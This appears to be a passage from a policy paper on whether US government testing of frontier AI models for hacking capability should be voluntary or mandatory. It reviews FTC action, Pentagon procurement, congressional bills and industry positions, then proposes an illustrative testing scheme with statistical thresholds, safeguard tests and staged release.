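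The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices. This makes it better suited to enforcing honesty than safety, because it can more easily act against a company that advertises a test it never ran than against one that promised nothing. The threat of enforcement could also discourage companies from making specific public promises.

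In the cybersecurity cases, procurement was the backstop that worked best at getting firms to sign up, but the government appears to have made little use of it for AI testing. No public rule seems to make participation in testing a condition of federal contracts. The government has used its buying power for other purposes. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. Developers might reasonably wonder whether the government would reward caution when it buys AI.

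### Should the tests stay voluntary?

President Trump opposes federal legislation and praises the developers' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports that Trump also argued that such complex models are very hard for outsiders to examine. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had already "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House AI task force. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls September's accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions open.

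The best argument for keeping testing voluntary combines Johnson's point with experience in other industries. Hacking benchmarks become outdated within months, and TSA had to rewrite its pipeline order after a year because the first version suited the wrong computers. Testers also need developers' help to get the most out of a model, and a company that fears a penalty has less reason to reveal its best techniques. The government had agreements with most leading American developers before anyone compelled them. Under a mandate, a developer might give testers only what the law required, much as Kwon and Johnson's results suggest for hospitals.

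These points are arguments against writing the test into a statute, but much weaker arguments against requiring developers to take it. Congress could make participation compulsory and let an agency change the tasks every month. The cooperation so far is also weak evidence of what developers would do without pressure, since OpenAI made its largest concession while a competitor was under export restrictions. An administration that governs by making examples of companies and telephoning them can be just as coercive as a law, and is less predictable for the companies.

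Mandatory rules have supporters inside and outside the industry. On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center goes further and wants legal liability and changes to the race between developers, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has proposed a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

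OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory rules too, covering testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It may have commercial motives, because a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small one, and a national rule would stop competitors from gaining by skipping the test. But that second motive is also a good public argument for a mandate, because a developer that would accept a delay if its rivals did the same needs somebody to make them accept it.

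Proposals in Congress have become more demanding since September. A Senate draft that month would have allowed the government to block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three newer bills, none of which overrides stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

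- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the developers use them internally as well as before release.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require a licence before release, with independent organisations doing the verification.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would also rely on independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

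Testing before internal use is an advantage, because several of the 2026 incidents happened during testing, before any release. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, they would match today's best closed models well before then.

A mandate would also have to avoid the failures of earlier compulsory schemes. TSA did not track compliance with its orders, and the defence department planned far more assessments than its assessors could easily handle. An American law would also not give testers early access to a model from Moonshot. If Congress required developers to buy an audit of their management systems, the result might be the same as it was for certification in the chemical industry.

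On balance, the argument for compulsory participation is stronger than the argument against it, because one developer that stays out can undo much of the benefit and gain commercially by doing so. The evidence that compulsion would reduce attacks is much weaker. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, and the pipeline orders produced little data on it.

### A worked design

A voluntary scheme could include most of what these cases suggest is missing, and Congress could later make it compulsory without changing the test. In the version below the numbers are only illustrative. Each developer would promise:

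1. To submit every new model that beats its own last tested model on a named public hacking benchmark. Pipeline operators could decide that none of their sites were critical, and this trigger would leave less room for that.
2. To hand over the model with its safeguards off, together with the tools, instructions and token limits that produced the developer's own best scores.
3. To delay release until the tests and any follow-up are complete. If the testers miss their deadline of 14 days for the first result, the developer may go ahead.
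4. To write these promises into its published safety framework, so that SB 53 applies to them.

The deadline in the third promise binds the testers as well as the developer, which the September accord's deadlines do not.

CAISI would choose the testers at random, so a developer could not pick a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they depend on the defence department for money rather than on developers. That dependence is a reason to let more than one centre repeat some of the tests.

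Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance of completing an attack on a simulated company network. If a model fails in all of 30 independent attempts, the testers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 10% under those conditions. With ten failures in ten attempts, they could be equally confident only that the rate is below about 26%. Any success in the 30 attempts would count as exceeding the threshold. This rule is deliberately cautious, and a model with a true rate of 1% would still be counted as exceeding the threshold about a quarter of the time. Such a false alarm would lead to a second test and a delay, rather than a ban.

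In the second test, the testers would try to get the same help from the version the public would use, with its safeguards on. The first test measures a capability, and this one measures a control, which the developer can improve if it fails.

| Result | What the developer does | What CAISI publishes |
|---|---|---|
| No success in 30 attempts | Releases the model | Test dates, number of attempts, token limit and result |
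| Some success, and the safeguards hold | Gives selected infrastructure companies 30 days' access, then releases the model widely | The same, plus the hours spent attacking the safeguards |
| Some success, and the safeguards fail | Does the same, but keeps the model to those companies until a corrected version passes | The same, plus the failure, once the developer has corrected it |
| Some success, and the developer wants to publish the weights | Offers a hosted version that has passed the second test, and waits until the infrastructure companies have had time to fix what they find | The same, plus the planned date for the weights |

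The tasks and the details of any attack would stay secret, but the names of the participating developers and the text of their promises would be public.

For example, a model completes the attack in six of 30 attempts. The testers report this on day 14 and bypass the safeguards on day 22. On day 30, the infrastructure companies receive the model and start looking for flaws in their own systems. The developer corrects the safeguards, the new version passes on day 52, and the wide release follows on day 60. Anyone can then read that the model exceeded the threshold, that its first safeguards failed, and that the developer changed them. No public record of a government test currently contains that sequence.

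Sixty days is roughly a third to a half of the lead over open models, so a developer would probably accept it only if its closest rivals did too. The scheme would therefore need nearly all of them to join from the start. Federal agencies could help by refusing to buy models from developers that stay out. The last row of the table is the weakest part of the design, because a developer that builds its reputation on publishing weights has little reason to join, and a foreign one could ignore the scheme altogether.

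The scheme could also produce evidence about outcomes, which most of the eight cases lack. If 40 infrastructure companies wanted early access, CAISI could pick 20 at random to receive it and give the others the model on the day of its wide release. It would then compare how many serious flaws each group fixed, and how many intrusions each suffered, over the following six months. The companies not picked could fairly complain, but GPT-5.6 went to only about 20 partners even without a draw. Intrusions are rare enough that one model would probably not show whether early access helped, so CAISI would have to repeat the draw for each model above the threshold and combine the results.
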